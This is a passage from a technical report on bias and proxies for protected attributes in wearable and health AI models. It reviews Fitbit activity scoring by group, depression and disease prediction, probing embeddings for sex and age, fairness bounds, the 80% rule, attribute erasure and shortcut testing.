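Yfantidou and colleagues blame proxies for the gaps in the attribute-blind model, citing earlier research in which step counts predicted gender, age and body mass index. They did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that people who walked little yesterday tend to walk little tomorrow, so a model will predict fewer active days for any group that walks less, even if it learns nothing else about the group. In the linear formula from "How much bias survives when the attribute is deleted", this part of the gap comes from *bX*, not from a penalty on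 the group.

It is also unclear who is worse off, because a lower goal may discourage a woman from walking more or may give her a target she can reach. The study treats it as ideal for every group to get high goals at the same rate, which assumes that all groups are equally able to be active. That is doubtful for people with joint problems.

When the researchers repeated the analysis on LifeSnaps, a dataset of 71 people, they found no significant gaps in the model's predictions. With so few people, a real gap could easily have gone undetected.

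### Three ways to score the same Fitbit data

A device's formulas can treat groups differently before anyone trains a model. *Analysis of Physical Activity Using Wearable Health Technology in US Adults* (2024) tested three ways to decide whether 13,947 All of Us participants met the 2008 US activity guidelines. The guidelines call for 150 minutes of moderate activity a week in bouts of at least ten minutes, with vigorous minutes counting double.

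- Fitbit's own algorithm sorts minutes by intensity, using a formula that the company does not publish.
- The heart-rate method counts a minute as moderate if the heart beats at 64% or more of its maximum rate, which it estimates as 208 − 0.7 × age.
- The step method counts a minute as moderate if it contains at least 100 steps.

The table gives the share of each group that met the guidelines.

| Group | Fitbit's algorithm | Heart rate | Steps |
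|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73.9% | 34.0% | 10.0% |
| Men | 89.8% | 36.8% | 13.6% |
| Women | 67.3% | 32.6% | 8.6% |
| White | 74.7% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Black | 62.6% | 33.9% | 6.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 83.7% | 28.8% | 13.0% |
| Hispanic | 71.9% | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Aged 18–29 | 73.2% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Aged 70 and over | 77.2% | 58.4% | 12.9% |

If the insurer gave a discount to customers who meet the guidelines, women would earn it 75% as often as men under Fitbit's algorithm, 89% under the heart-rate method and 63% under the step method. Only the heart-rate method would satisfy the 80% rule. Black customers would earn the discount almost as often as White customers under the heart-rate method, but only 56% as often under the step method. Asian customers would earn it more often than White customers under two of the methods and less often under the third.

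The heart-rate method takes age as an input, and its inaccurate adjustment for this protected attribute probably creates much of its age gap. A 25-year-old needs a heart rate of about 122 beats a minute for moderate activity, and a 75-year-old needs only about 100. According to the study, the formula underestimates older people's maximum heart rate, which makes their threshold too easy to reach.

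The heart-rate method does not use sex as an input, and the researchers suspect that this inflates its estimates of women's activity, because women tend to have higher heart rates. The small gap between men and women may therefore be partly an error. Readings are also less accurate on darker skin, so the small gap between Black and White participants is hard to interpret.

The step method uses neither age nor sex. Women usually take more steps per minute than men, so a threshold of 100 steps per minute should be slightly easier for them to reach. The lower figure for women therefore probably reflects less brisk walking, although the method also misses cycling and swimming. By the step method, 21.6% of participants met the newer 2018 guidelines, which drop the ten-minute rule. After adjustment for age, ethnicity and body mass index, women's odds of meeting them were still 34% lower than men's.

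People outside Fitbit cannot tell whether its algorithm uses sex or age. The study had no independent measurement of activity, so it could not show which method measures the gaps most accurately. Earlier research cited in the study found that Fitbits recorded far more active minutes than research-grade sensors did, so 73.9% is probably much too high.

### Depression and phone data

In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect depression from two weeks of phone data. The inputs were location, phone use, and sleep times estimated from when people unlocked their screens. They included no demographic details. Among 650 US adults, the best model had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It did worse than guessing for people who were unemployed (0.46), had family incomes below $20,000 (0.46)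 or lacked health insurance (0.45).

The researchers also paired healthy people from each group with depressed people from all the other groups. A good model would nearly always give the healthy person the lower score, but this model did so only 38% of the time when the healthy person was unemployed. It tended to give higher scores to older, female, Black and low-income people, whether or not they were depressed. A clinic that used the scores to decide whom to call would miss many depressed people who were young, male or employed.

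The same behaviour can be linked to depression in opposite ways in different groups. More phone use in the morning was associated with less depression among people aged 18 to 25, but with more among those aged 65 to 74. Regular daily movement was associated with less depression among employed people, but with more among people on disability. The model learned one rule for everyone and generally treated morning phone use as a sign of good health. Younger people used their phones more in the morning, which may be why the model underestimated their risk.

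Morning phone use is therefore a proxy for age here, and a model without age cannot determine which rule applies. Adding age might not solve the problem, however, because Adler and colleagues cite earlier work in which demographic details did not improve such predictions. Their findings about older people are also uncertain, because only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74 and much of the data dates from the Covid-19 pandemic.

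More recent studies report much higher accuracy. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, gives a pooled AUROC of 0.96. But accuracy in one dataset often does not carry over to another. *OAK-Mind* (2026) describes earlier research in which location data predicted depression much less accurately in a large, diverse sample than among students.

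Studies that compare a model's accuracy between groups are often too small to show whether a difference is real. In *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) followed 95 South Korean adults for two weeks and predicted whether each person's symptoms would increase, decrease or stay the same. The anxiety predictions were right for 67% of men and 53% of women, and for 70% of participants over 27 and 50% of younger ones. Neither gap was statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, a gap would have to be at least 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

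Proxies in the phone data probably explain little of these gaps, because the phone data contributed little to the predictions. The model also received each person's symptom score at the start. Without that score, accuracy for anxiety fell from 65% to 53%, close to the 49% that predicting "no change" for everyone would have achieved.

Deleting demographic details may make almost no difference to larger models trained on wearable data. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) compares ways of predicting mild depression. Hand-designed summaries of the sensor data gave an AUROC of 0.682 without demographic details and 0.705 with them. A model called SensorFM reached 0.726 without them and 0.730 with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

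SensorFM's embeddings may already contain most of the information that demographic details would add. They predict age with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual age. This does not prove that the model uses age to predict depression. It may instead detect signs of depression directly, leaving little for demographic details to add.

### Disease predictions from watches

Erturk and colleagues compared the accuracy of their Apple models across groups on several tasks. One was to detect weeks close to a self-reported respiratory infection. The table gives the AUROC for this task by ethnicity. The baseline is a simpler model that took demographic information as input.

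| Model | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.628 | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.629 |
| Behavioural embedding | 0.749 | 0.766 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pulse-sensor embedding | 0.729 | 0.721 | 0.697 | 0.637 |
| Both embeddings | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.690 | 0.633 |

The baseline was equally accurate for Black and White participants. Using both embeddings instead raised the AUROC by 0.134 for White participants but by only 0.004 for Black participants. An overall average would not show this gap, because most participants were White.

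A shortage of training data on Black participants cannot fully explain the gap, because the training cohort had almost as few Asian participants, and their AUROC rose the most. Poor pulse readings on darker skin might contribute, but the gap was just as large for the behavioural embedding, which uses heart rate as only one of many kinds of data. Groups may also differ in how reliably they report infections, in which case the gap would come partly from the labels. The published results cannot separate these causes.

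Other tasks produced different patterns. With both embeddings, the AUROC for detecting smokers was 0.82 for both Black and White participants, but 0.86 for women and 0.78 for men.

For heart failure, the behavioural embedding had an AUROC of 0.82 among participants over 47 but only 0.62 among those aged 33 or younger. Erturk and colleagues suggest that the model relies on demographic information in the embedding. A model that mostly identifies people whose data resemble an older person's will do badly in a group where everyone is young. But only about 29 of the younger participants had heart failure, and their illness may have had different causes than heart failure in older people. The researchers did not test which explanation is right.

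Age gaps like this one may often go unnoticed. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 67% compared results by sex and 64% by race or ethnicity, but only 36% by age.

None of these studies isolates the effect of proxies in a wearable product that people use. The depression and disease models were built for research, and Fitbit's algorithm is in use but secret. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias in the care algorithm because they had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict, and independent records of patients' health. Researchers would need similar access to a watch maker's model. They would also have to separate the effect of proxies from the other causes of a gap, using the methods in "Testing whether a model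 uses the attribute".

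## Testing whether data or embeddings contain the attribute

The insurer can use a probe to test whether its table, or an embedding, still contains information about sex. A sound test has six steps:

1. Obtain the true attribute for a sample of people.
2. Put all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set.
3. Train several probes, linear and nonlinear, and choose between them using only the people in the training set.
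4. Score the chosen probe on the test set and compare the result with guessing.
5. Calculate an interval by resampling people, not days.
6. Repeat the test on another population or device.

The labels can come from people who aren't the insurer's customers. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings that systems use to recognise people by gait, typing, gaze or voice. It points out that someone with access to such a system could run a public dataset through it, train a probe on the results and apply the probe to new users. Labels from a volunteer study may be better than the sex in a customer's watch profile, because a wrong profile entry changes both the label and the calorie column, and the probe is then scored as correct for predicting the wrong sex.

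### Splitting by person

The test set must not include anyone whose data was used in training, because models trained on wearable data can often identify the person the data came from, according to *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a simple example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings, and a model has to detect the disease from walking speed. If researchers split the recordings at random, the training set contains each person's speed and diagnosis, and the model is 100% accurate. If they hold out one person at a time, the model misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

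The insurer would make the same mistake if it trained a probe on customers' weekday data and tested it on the same customers' weekend data. Surma and colleagues avoided this by keeping all seven days of a participant's step counts in either the training set or the test set.

To measure how much a test gains from recognising people, an analyst can reassign the sex labels at random, keeping all of each person's days under one label. The features then have no real relationship with the labels, so the AUROC should be near 0.5. If it is still 0.8 when the data is split by day, the probe is recognising people.

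*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a response to the Parkinson's example, argues that splitting by person makes the test data systematically different from the training data, so the accuracy estimate can be wrong. This is a fair criticism of a study with four people, where leaving one out changes the training set a great deal, but it matters much less with thousands of customers. The insurer also wants to know whether its table reveals the sex of people whose sex it has not recorded, and only a split by person tests that.

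### Choosing probes

Plotting data or embeddings is not enough to rule out that they contain an attribute. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), plots of the embeddings showed no clear separation between groups, but linear, nearest-neighbour and neural-network probes all predicted sex and age better than chance. Surma and colleagues' plots of raw step counts did not separate men from women either.

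A linear probe, which adds up weighted features, can miss information that a more flexible probe would find. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that a linear probe can recover gender from voice embeddings, but that age and accent often require a nonlinear one. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information from chest X-ray embeddings after applying a removal method that targets only linear information.

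A probe's high score on its own training data is weak evidence that the data contain the attribute. A linear probe trained on 4,536 cells per person from only 1,000 people can usually fit any assignment of sexes perfectly, including a random one. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025), linear probes distinguished groups of faces in the training data but failed on new faces.

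A probe may fail to find an attribute that the data does contain, so it helps to test the probe on an added proxy of known strength. Ceccon and colleagues created artificial proxies by adding random noise to the protected attribute. If sex is coded 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the resulting column alone should give an AUROC of 0.64. A probe that cannot detect this column among the insurer's other data would probably miss a real proxy of the same strength.

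Tests of embeddings need another control. A common test freezes a trained disease model, replaces its last layer and trains the new layer to predict a protected attribute. According to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, this is not enough to show that the disease model has learned to encode the attribute. The new layer may be using information that almost any processing of the data would preserve. Running the same test on an untrained network, or on one trained for an unrelated task, shows how much of the score is due to such information.

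### Chance levels and intervals

If 90% of customers are White, a probe that labels everyone White is 90% accurate. Its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups, is 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC is also 0.5 for a useless probe, whatever the size of the groups.

Khan and colleagues trained four types of probe and reported the accuracy of the strongest. They compared accuracy for gender with a 50% baseline, although some of their datasets have more men than women. On one set of eye-movement recordings, from 55 men and 41 women, the probe was right 56.9% of the time. Always guessing "male" would be right 57.3% of the time, unless the researchers balanced the test set.

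The researchers' best result for typing was 69% accuracy, on a dataset of 60 men and 39 women. The published percentages for this dataset are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests a test set of 42 cases. If so, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 81% and includes 61%, the accuracy of always guessing "male". The researchers also reported only the strongest of four probes, which inflates the figure if they chose it by its test score.

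A confidence interval must reflect the number of people in the test set, because a thousand days of data from ten customers contain only ten independent examples of a person's sex. One way to compute such an interval is to redraw the test set many times by picking people at random, with replacement, and including all of each person's days. The spread of the resulting scores gives the interval.

### Other populations and devices

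*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested four models on two collections of brain scans, splitting the scans by person. For every model, the balanced accuracy (1 minus the balanced error rate) of sex probes was 2 to 8 percentage points higher on the second collection than on the first.

The differences were larger for gait. Khan and colleagues tested five model designs on two datasets of recordings, one of 53 people and one of 640. One design predicted gender with 50% accuracy on the smaller dataset and 62% on the larger, while another reached 70% on both. Chance could explain some of these differences because the smaller dataset had so few people. An insurer that tested only the first design on the smaller dataset would have concluded that gait embeddings do not reveal gender.

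### What a probe score bounds

A probe's balanced error rate also limits how unequally any later decision can treat the groups. Suppose the insurer uses its table to decide who gets a discount, and the rule selects a share *m* of men and a smaller share *w* of women. We can turn this rule into a probe by guessing "man" for everyone it selects and "woman" for everyone else. The guess is wrong for 1 − *m* of the men and *w* of the women, so:

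Balanced error rate = (1 − *m* + *w*) / 2

The selection-rate gap is *m* − *w*. Rearranging gives:

Selection-rate gap = 1 − 2 × balanced error rate

Let *B* be the lowest balanced error rate that any probe could achieve from the table. The rule's balanced error rate cannot be lower than *B*, so the gap cannot be larger than 1 − 2*B*. If *B* is 0.30, the gap can be at most 0.40, so a rule could select 60% of men and 20% of women, but not 70% and 20%. A rule that selects everyone the best probe labels "man" has the largest possible gap.

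Menon and Williamson (2017) proved this relationship between the gap and the balanced error rate in *The cost of fairness in classification*. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) applied the bound to a company that sells embeddings without knowing how buyers will use them. The bound covers both a buyer who cares only about accuracy and one who deliberately discriminates, as long as they use only the embeddings.

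The next table converts some of the AUROCs from earlier in the report, assuming the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group.

| Features and groups | AUROC | Balanced error rate | Largest possible gap, if no better probe exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly sleep, White and Black adults | 0.71 | 34.8% | 30 points |
| One week of step counts, men and women | 0.78 | 29.3% | 41 points |
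| Weekly summaries of 27 Apple measurements, men and women | 0.931 | 14.7% | 71 points |
| Apple's behavioural embedding, men and women | 0.999 | 1.4% | 97 points |

A heart disease prediction model will usually have a much smaller gap than these, because it is not trained to separate men from women. The bound allows almost any gap for Apple's embedding.

Nobody can observe *B* directly. Apart from luck in the test set, a trained probe can't do better than the best possible one, so 1 − 2 × its error tends to understate the largest possible gap. Madras and colleagues warn that a company relying on a weak probe will underestimate how unfairly a buyer could act. With 100 men and 100 women in the test set, a measured error of 0.30 has a 95% sampling interval of about 0.24 to 0.36, which gives a gap of 0.27 to 0.53 for that probe. The interval does not account for better, untried probes. If the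 error is still falling as the analyst adds training data, *B* is probably lower than the current estimate.

The bound also does not cover unequal error rates. Suppose an app flags 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and 20 people of each sex later develop heart disease. The app flagged 18 of the 20 men who develop it but only 8 of the 20 women. The flag is useless for predicting sex because equal shares of men and women have it, but the app misses 10% of the men who develop heart disease and 60% of the women.

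Madras and colleagues bound this kind of gap with a probe that also receives the outcome. Among people who become sick, the app flags 90% of men and 40% of women, so guessing "man" for everyone flagged and "woman" for everyone else has a balanced error rate of 0.25. For this group, the earlier formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, the gap between 90% and 40%. The same calculation for healthy people bounds the gap in false alarms. The insurer would need a sample that records both sex and later illness to run this test.

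Chance-level probe accuracy is not always desirable either. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that when an outcome is more common in one group, a model that selects both groups at the same rate cannot have very low error in both. If 20% of men and 10% of women develop heart disease and the app flags 15% of each, it must be wrong about at least 5% of the men and 5% of the women.

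### A test based on the 80% rule

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned the link between probes and decisions into a test for a US legal standard. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and intelligence test requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, without requiring proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Regulators often use the 80% rule to identify such cases.

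Their test lets an auditor check the data without seeing the company's algorithm. If the company selects a share *β* of the disadvantaged group, an algorithm that fails the 80% rule must select at least 1.25*β* of the other group, so the two selection rates differ by at least *β*/4. By the formula above, the algorithm's balanced error rate as a probe for the attribute is at most 1/2 − *β*/8. If the best probe has a higher error than that, no algorithm that selects at least a share *β* of the disadvantaged group can fail the 80% rule.

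This test is very demanding for watch data. The wellness app in "Protected attributes, proxies and attribute-blind models" offered heart checks to 17% of women, which makes the threshold 1/2 − 0.17/8 = 0.479. On the same normal-curve assumption, the AUROC for sex would have to be below 0.53 to pass. Daily steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.59 in All of Us. Even if the app selected half of all women, the AUROC limit would only rise to about 0.59. Failing the test means that the data would allow the app to discriminate, not that the app does so.

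Feldman and colleagues tried the test on a firefighters' promotion exam, German credit records and US income data. They also made altered versions of each dataset with less information about the protected attribute. All three original datasets led to decisions that failed the 80% rule. The datasets that passed the test produced only a few violations, all very close to the threshold, and Feldman and colleagues attribute these to errors in estimating *β*. Their probe was linear, so the test could wrongly pass data that reveals the attribute through nonlinear patterns.

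The test is weakest when a company selects very few people. A rule that selects 1% of men and 0.5% of women clearly fails the 80% rule, but its balanced error rate is 0.4975, almost the same as guessing. Menon and Williamson show that a high balanced error rate alone therefore cannot rule out a violation. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that an employer could exploit it by interviewing many people from a protected group without hiring them. An insurer that passes the test for a discount given to half its customers would have to repeat it for a programme that admits 2%.

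### Finding the responsible features

Once a probe has found a leak, the insurer can look for the columns that cause it by removing a group of related columns, such as everything to do with calories, then retraining the probe and seeing how far the AUROC falls. This works better than removing one column at a time when columns overlap. Removing only resting calories, for example, may change nothing if total and active calories remain. It also helps to train a probe on the group alone. If that probe scores well but removing the group makes little difference, other columns contain the same information.

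Ranking columns by their individual correlation with sex can miss combinations of columns that reveal it. Suppose half of all men are active both in the evenings and at weekends, and the other half at neither time. Half of all women are active only in the evenings, and the other half only at weekends. Each column then has the same average for men and women, but the two columns together identify everyone's sex. A linear probe would also miss this, while a small decision tree would find it.

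Surma and colleagues summarised the step counts for each part of the week with five statistics and tested all 31 combinations. In the fixed-window tests, the highest count was the best single statistic and the median was the worst, but the two together predicted age and sex better than any other combination. Testing every combination of the 27 Apple measurements would take about 134 million probes, so an analyst has to test them in groups.

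Combinations of more than two statistics generally did worse in that study. Extra columns can never make the best possible probe worse, because it doesn't have to use them, but they can make a probe trained on 800 people worse. If the AUROC rises when the insurer deletes a column, that is because the probe had too little data, not because the table became more revealing.

Mutual information is an alternative to correlation that also detects curved relationships. It measures how much knowing a feature *X* reduces uncertainty about an attribute *A*:

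*I*(*X*; *A*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *a*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *a*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*a*))]

The sum runs over every combination of values. The result is zero only if the two variables are independent, and for two groups of equal size it cannot exceed 1 bit. Mutual information could be above zero even when the correlation between sleep and age is zero, for example if older customers include more very short and very long sleepers than younger ones but sleep the same amount on average.

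Even a little mutual information can matter. A probe that is right about 70% of men and 70% of women provides only 0.12 bits about sex, but would allow a 40-point gap between men's and women's selection rates. Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information. If an analyst sorts 200 people into 20 ranges of step count, the estimate will average about 0.07 bits even if steps and sex are unrelated. Shuffling the sex labels and recalculating shows how much of a result is due to this inflation. Calculating mutual information one column at a time also misses what columns reveal in combination. In the evenings and weekends example, each column alone provides 0 bits about sex, but the two together provide 1 bit.

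### Conditional-independence tests

A conditional-independence test checks whether a column still reveals something about the attribute once other columns are known. For example, distance calculated from steps and stride length is correlated with sex, but adds no information about it once those two figures are known. Resting calories, however, still reveal sex after accounting for weight, height and age.

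One way to run the test is to shuffle a column among people with similar values in the other columns. If the probe gets worse on the shuffled data, the column contains information about the attribute that the other columns don't. If the probe does not get worse, the column may still be unsafe to keep. Distance, for example, passes this test but still reveals stride length if the insurer deletes the stride column.

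*Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) uses such tests to find proxies when nobody has recorded the attribute. It compares customers who complained about an unfair score with all customers. Suppose sex affects both step length and resting calories, so the two columns are correlated even among customers of the same height and weight. If only women complain, sex does not vary among the complainants, and this correlation disappears in their data. The algorithm looks for pairs of columns that behave this way and marks both as proxies.

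The method assumes that all the complainants belong to one group, which the insurer could not check without the missing attribute. It can also fail if both columns influence who complains, because selecting people on two columns can create a correlation between them. Chance can also produce false alarms. The 27 Apple measurements form 351 pairs, so testing each pair once at the usual 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms even if every pair were independent.

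### One attribute standing in for another

A probe for one attribute may be detecting another. Among the 26 people in the gait study by Riaz and colleagues, the women averaged 52 years of age and the men 44. Ranking them by age alone would distinguish women from men with an AUROC of about 0.67, so a probe for sex could have gained some of its accuracy by detecting age.

The model that Surma and colleagues built to predict education from step counts seemed to detect mostly age. Another check uses their published correlations, which were −0.21 between education and age and −0.13 between education and being female. By the conversion used earlier for *R*², ranking participants by their true age would give an AUROC for education of about 0.62, and using both age and sex would give about 0.64. The model's AUROC was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.037 across the five rounds of testing, so the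 step counts could add almost nothing beyond age and sex.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest AUROC a probe can reach for one attribute by detecting only another, when both attributes have two values. Suppose 60% of an insurer's Black customers and 40% of its White customers received a free watch. A probe that detects only who got a watch can tell Black from White customers with an AUROC of at most 0.60, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares. A probe that reaches 0.70 on new customers must be detecting something else as well. A score of 0.58 is inconclusive, because the probe may be detecting only the free watch or may have missed other information.

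A more direct test is to calculate the AUROC separately among customers with a free watch and those without. He and colleagues average the two figures, weighting each by the number of Black–White pairs it compares. They recommend also checking each figure, because the average can hide a leak in one group. In their chest X-ray data, after an attempt to remove information about chest tubes from the embeddings, a probe detected the tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, but it could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis.

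Age takes more care because it has many values. Comparing only people within two or three years of each other would remove most of its effect, but leaves fewer pairs and a wider interval. Testing the education model separately on people under and over 55 would not be enough, because a 30-year-old and a 54-year-old would still be in the same group. To account for several attributes, an analyst can instead train one model on age, sex and device type, and another on those plus the step counts. If the second predicts education no better for new people, the test has found no information about education in the step counts beyond what the other three attributes already reveal.

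## Testing whether a model uses the attribute

A probe can recover sex from a model's embedding even if the model doesn't use sex to compute its score. For example, the embedding may contain one number that tracks fitness and another that tracks sex, while the score depends only on the first.

How strongly a model encodes an attribute is also a poor guide to how unfair the model is. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. In one version of the training data, patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than patients without it. In another, the ages roughly matched. The paper compares models from both versions whose embeddings predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among patients with the same true diagnosis,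 the odds that a model flagged them changed by about 47% per decade of age after training on unequal ages, and by 1.6% after training on matched ages.

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, an analyst has to compare its outputs for similar people, change its inputs or its embedding, or read its rules.

### Comparing accuracy within age groups

Apple's behavioural model detects heart failure much less accurately in younger people. Erturk and colleagues suspect that it relies on demographic information, which helps little among people of similar age. The table compares its AUROC with those of the other Apple models and gives approximate numbers of cases.

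| Participants | Cases | Behavioural embedding | Pulse-sensor embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 257 | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.889 |
| Aged 33 or under | 29 | 0.618 | 0.751 | 0.737 |
| Aged 34–46 | 58 | 0.763 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| Over 47 | 169 | 0.815 | 0.889 | 0.884 |

The behavioural model is almost as good as the pulse-sensor model overall but much worse for young people. The amount of demographic information in its embedding can't explain this, because the pulse-sensor embedding predicts age more accurately.

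Testing within narrow age groups can lower any model's AUROC, even if the model never estimates age. Suppose the risk of a rare heart disease depends only on how stiff a person's arteries are, and rises 4.5-fold with each standard deviation of stiffness. If stiffness follows a normal curve, a model that measures it perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.86. Now suppose age explains 64% of the variance in stiffness. Among people of the same age, the standard deviation of stiffness is only 0.6 times as large, so sick and healthy people are harder to tell apart and the AUROC falls to 0.74, even though the model still measures stiffness perfectly.

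The same effect may explain some of Apple's other results. The share of participants taking calcium-channel blockers, a treatment for high blood pressure, rises from under 2% in the youngest age group to 14% in the oldest. The behavioural model's AUROC for detecting their use was 0.804 overall but between 0.68 and 0.75 within age groups, and the pulse-sensor model's AUROC fell by more. Smoking varies less with age, and the behavioural model's AUROC for detecting it fell only from 0.843 to between 0.79 and 0.82.

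Comparing two models in the same age group is therefore more informative than comparing one model with its own overall figure, but it still doesn't answer the heart-failure question. The youngest group has 29 cases, and the two models' 95% intervals overlap, at 0.52 to 0.72 for the behavioural model and 0.65 to 0.84 for the pulse-sensor model. The pulse signal may also just contain more direct signs of heart failure in young people.

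The drop from the overall figures to those for each sex is also suspect because some of the reported AUROCs are inconsistent with each other. Heart failure was about equally common in men and women, yet the behavioural model's AUROC was 0.858 overall, 0.830 for men and 0.802 for women. For the simple baseline, the figures were 0.824, 0.632 and 0.597, which can't all come from one set of scores. Even if the baseline had correctly ranked every pair of a man and a woman in which only one had heart failure, its overall AUROC would have been at most about 0.81.

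The insurer could improve on this test by comparing each sick customer only with healthy customers of the same age, and by training a second model on age alone. If the age-only model predicts almost as well overall as the health model, and the health model does little better than guessing among people of the same age, the health model is probably estimating little more than age.

### Erasing the attribute and measuring again

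A more direct test is to erase the attribute from the embedding and see what changes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* did this with chest X-rays to test whether demographic information in embeddings contributes to unfair diagnoses, and whether it helps reveal which patients were in the training data.

The researchers trained small disease classifiers on embeddings from existing image models, using data from 15,000 patients in the public CheXpert collection. They then removed the information about sex, race and age that a linear probe could read from the embeddings, and trained the classifiers again. Their main measure of fairness was underdiagnosis, the share of abnormal X-rays that a classifier labels as normal. The table shows how many percentage points higher this share was in each group than in its comparison group. It covers neural-network classifiers trained on embeddings from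 two models, BiomedCLIP, which was trained on captioned images from scientific papers, and RAD-DINO, which was trained on X-rays.

| Group and comparison | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with 60–80 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40–60, compared with 60–80 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black, compared with White | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

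For patients under 40, the gap narrowed by 11.3 points with BiomedCLIP (95% interval 7.3 to 15.3) and 3.5 points with RAD-DINO (2.7 to 4.2), though these intervals are based on only three training runs. The changes in the racial gap could be due to chance. With BiomedCLIP, patients over 80 went from being underdiagnosed slightly less often than the comparison group to slightly more often. Gaps between men and women were close to zero throughout. Erasure lowered the classifiers' AUROC for disease by 0.01 to 0.02.

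These results suggest that the classifiers had been using age. RAD-DINO's smaller improvement fits that explanation, because its embedding retained more age information after erasure. A nonlinear probe could still predict age group with an AUROC of 0.69 from RAD-DINO, compared with 0.56 from BiomedCLIP. The classifiers were also nonlinear, so they could also have used the remaining information. But two embeddings from one dataset are not enough to confirm the pattern.

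Erasure can also remove signs of disease. If hearts tend to be larger in older patients, removing everything that varies linearly with age also removes some information about heart size. The gap might then change even if the classifier had never used age as a substitute for illness. The analyst can roughly check how much any loss of information changes the gap by removing the same number of randomly chosen directions from the embedding. The analyst should also look at each group's error rate, because the gap between young and old can narrow if the model starts missing more disease in older patients.

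If erasing an attribute has no effect, the model may still be using information that erasure left behind. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.994, so the lack of change in the sex gap is almost no evidence of whether those classifiers used sex.

The X-ray study retrained its classifiers after erasure, so its results show how a replacement model would behave. To test whether its current model uses sex, an insurer can instead keep the final layer unchanged and feed it embeddings from which sex has been erased.

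Erasing demographics did not make membership inference harder. In this privacy attack, an attacker uses a classifier's outputs to tell whether a particular X-ray was in its training set. The researchers tested the attack on 200 classifiers of each type, each trained on a random half of the patients. The attacker's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after it for the most vulnerable type of classifier, and 0.568 both times for the least vulnerable.

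Patients whose demographics were easiest to read from the embedding were no easier to identify as members of the training set. Across 72 comparisons in CheXpert, the correlation between the two was never stronger than 0.035. In a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, 22 of 28 comparisons also ruled out anything stronger than a very weak link. The other six all concerned age, and in those, patients whose age was easiest to read were slightly harder to identify.

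Vulnerability depended much more on how the researchers trained the classifiers. With RAD-DINO, training a neural network for 30 passes through the data instead of five raised the attacker's AUROC from 0.694 to 0.907 without improving diagnosis. Patients with unusual X-rays were also easier to identify. An insurer that erases sex from its embeddings may reduce bias, but it should not tell customers that this protects their privacy.

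### Varying how strongly the model encodes the attribute

Erasure compares two versions of a model. Shortcut testing, the method that Brown and colleagues proposed, compares more than a hundred. It has four steps:

1. Add a second output to the disease model that predicts age from the same embedding.
2. During training, scale the corrections that this output sends back to the shared layers. Positive scaling makes the embedding reveal more about age, and negative scaling makes it reveal less.
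3. For each trained model, measure how well a linear probe predicts age from the embedding, and how much the model's error rates vary with age.
4. Check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

The researchers used 25 scaling values and five random starting points, giving 125 models for each dataset. The table shows the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness. A positive figure means that models that encode the attribute more strongly tend to be less fair.

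| Condition and attribute | Difference in average age between people with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age (original data) | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age (unequal ages) | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age (matched ages) | About 0 | −0.12 |
| Enlarged heart, race | Not applicable | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | 19 years | 0.18 |

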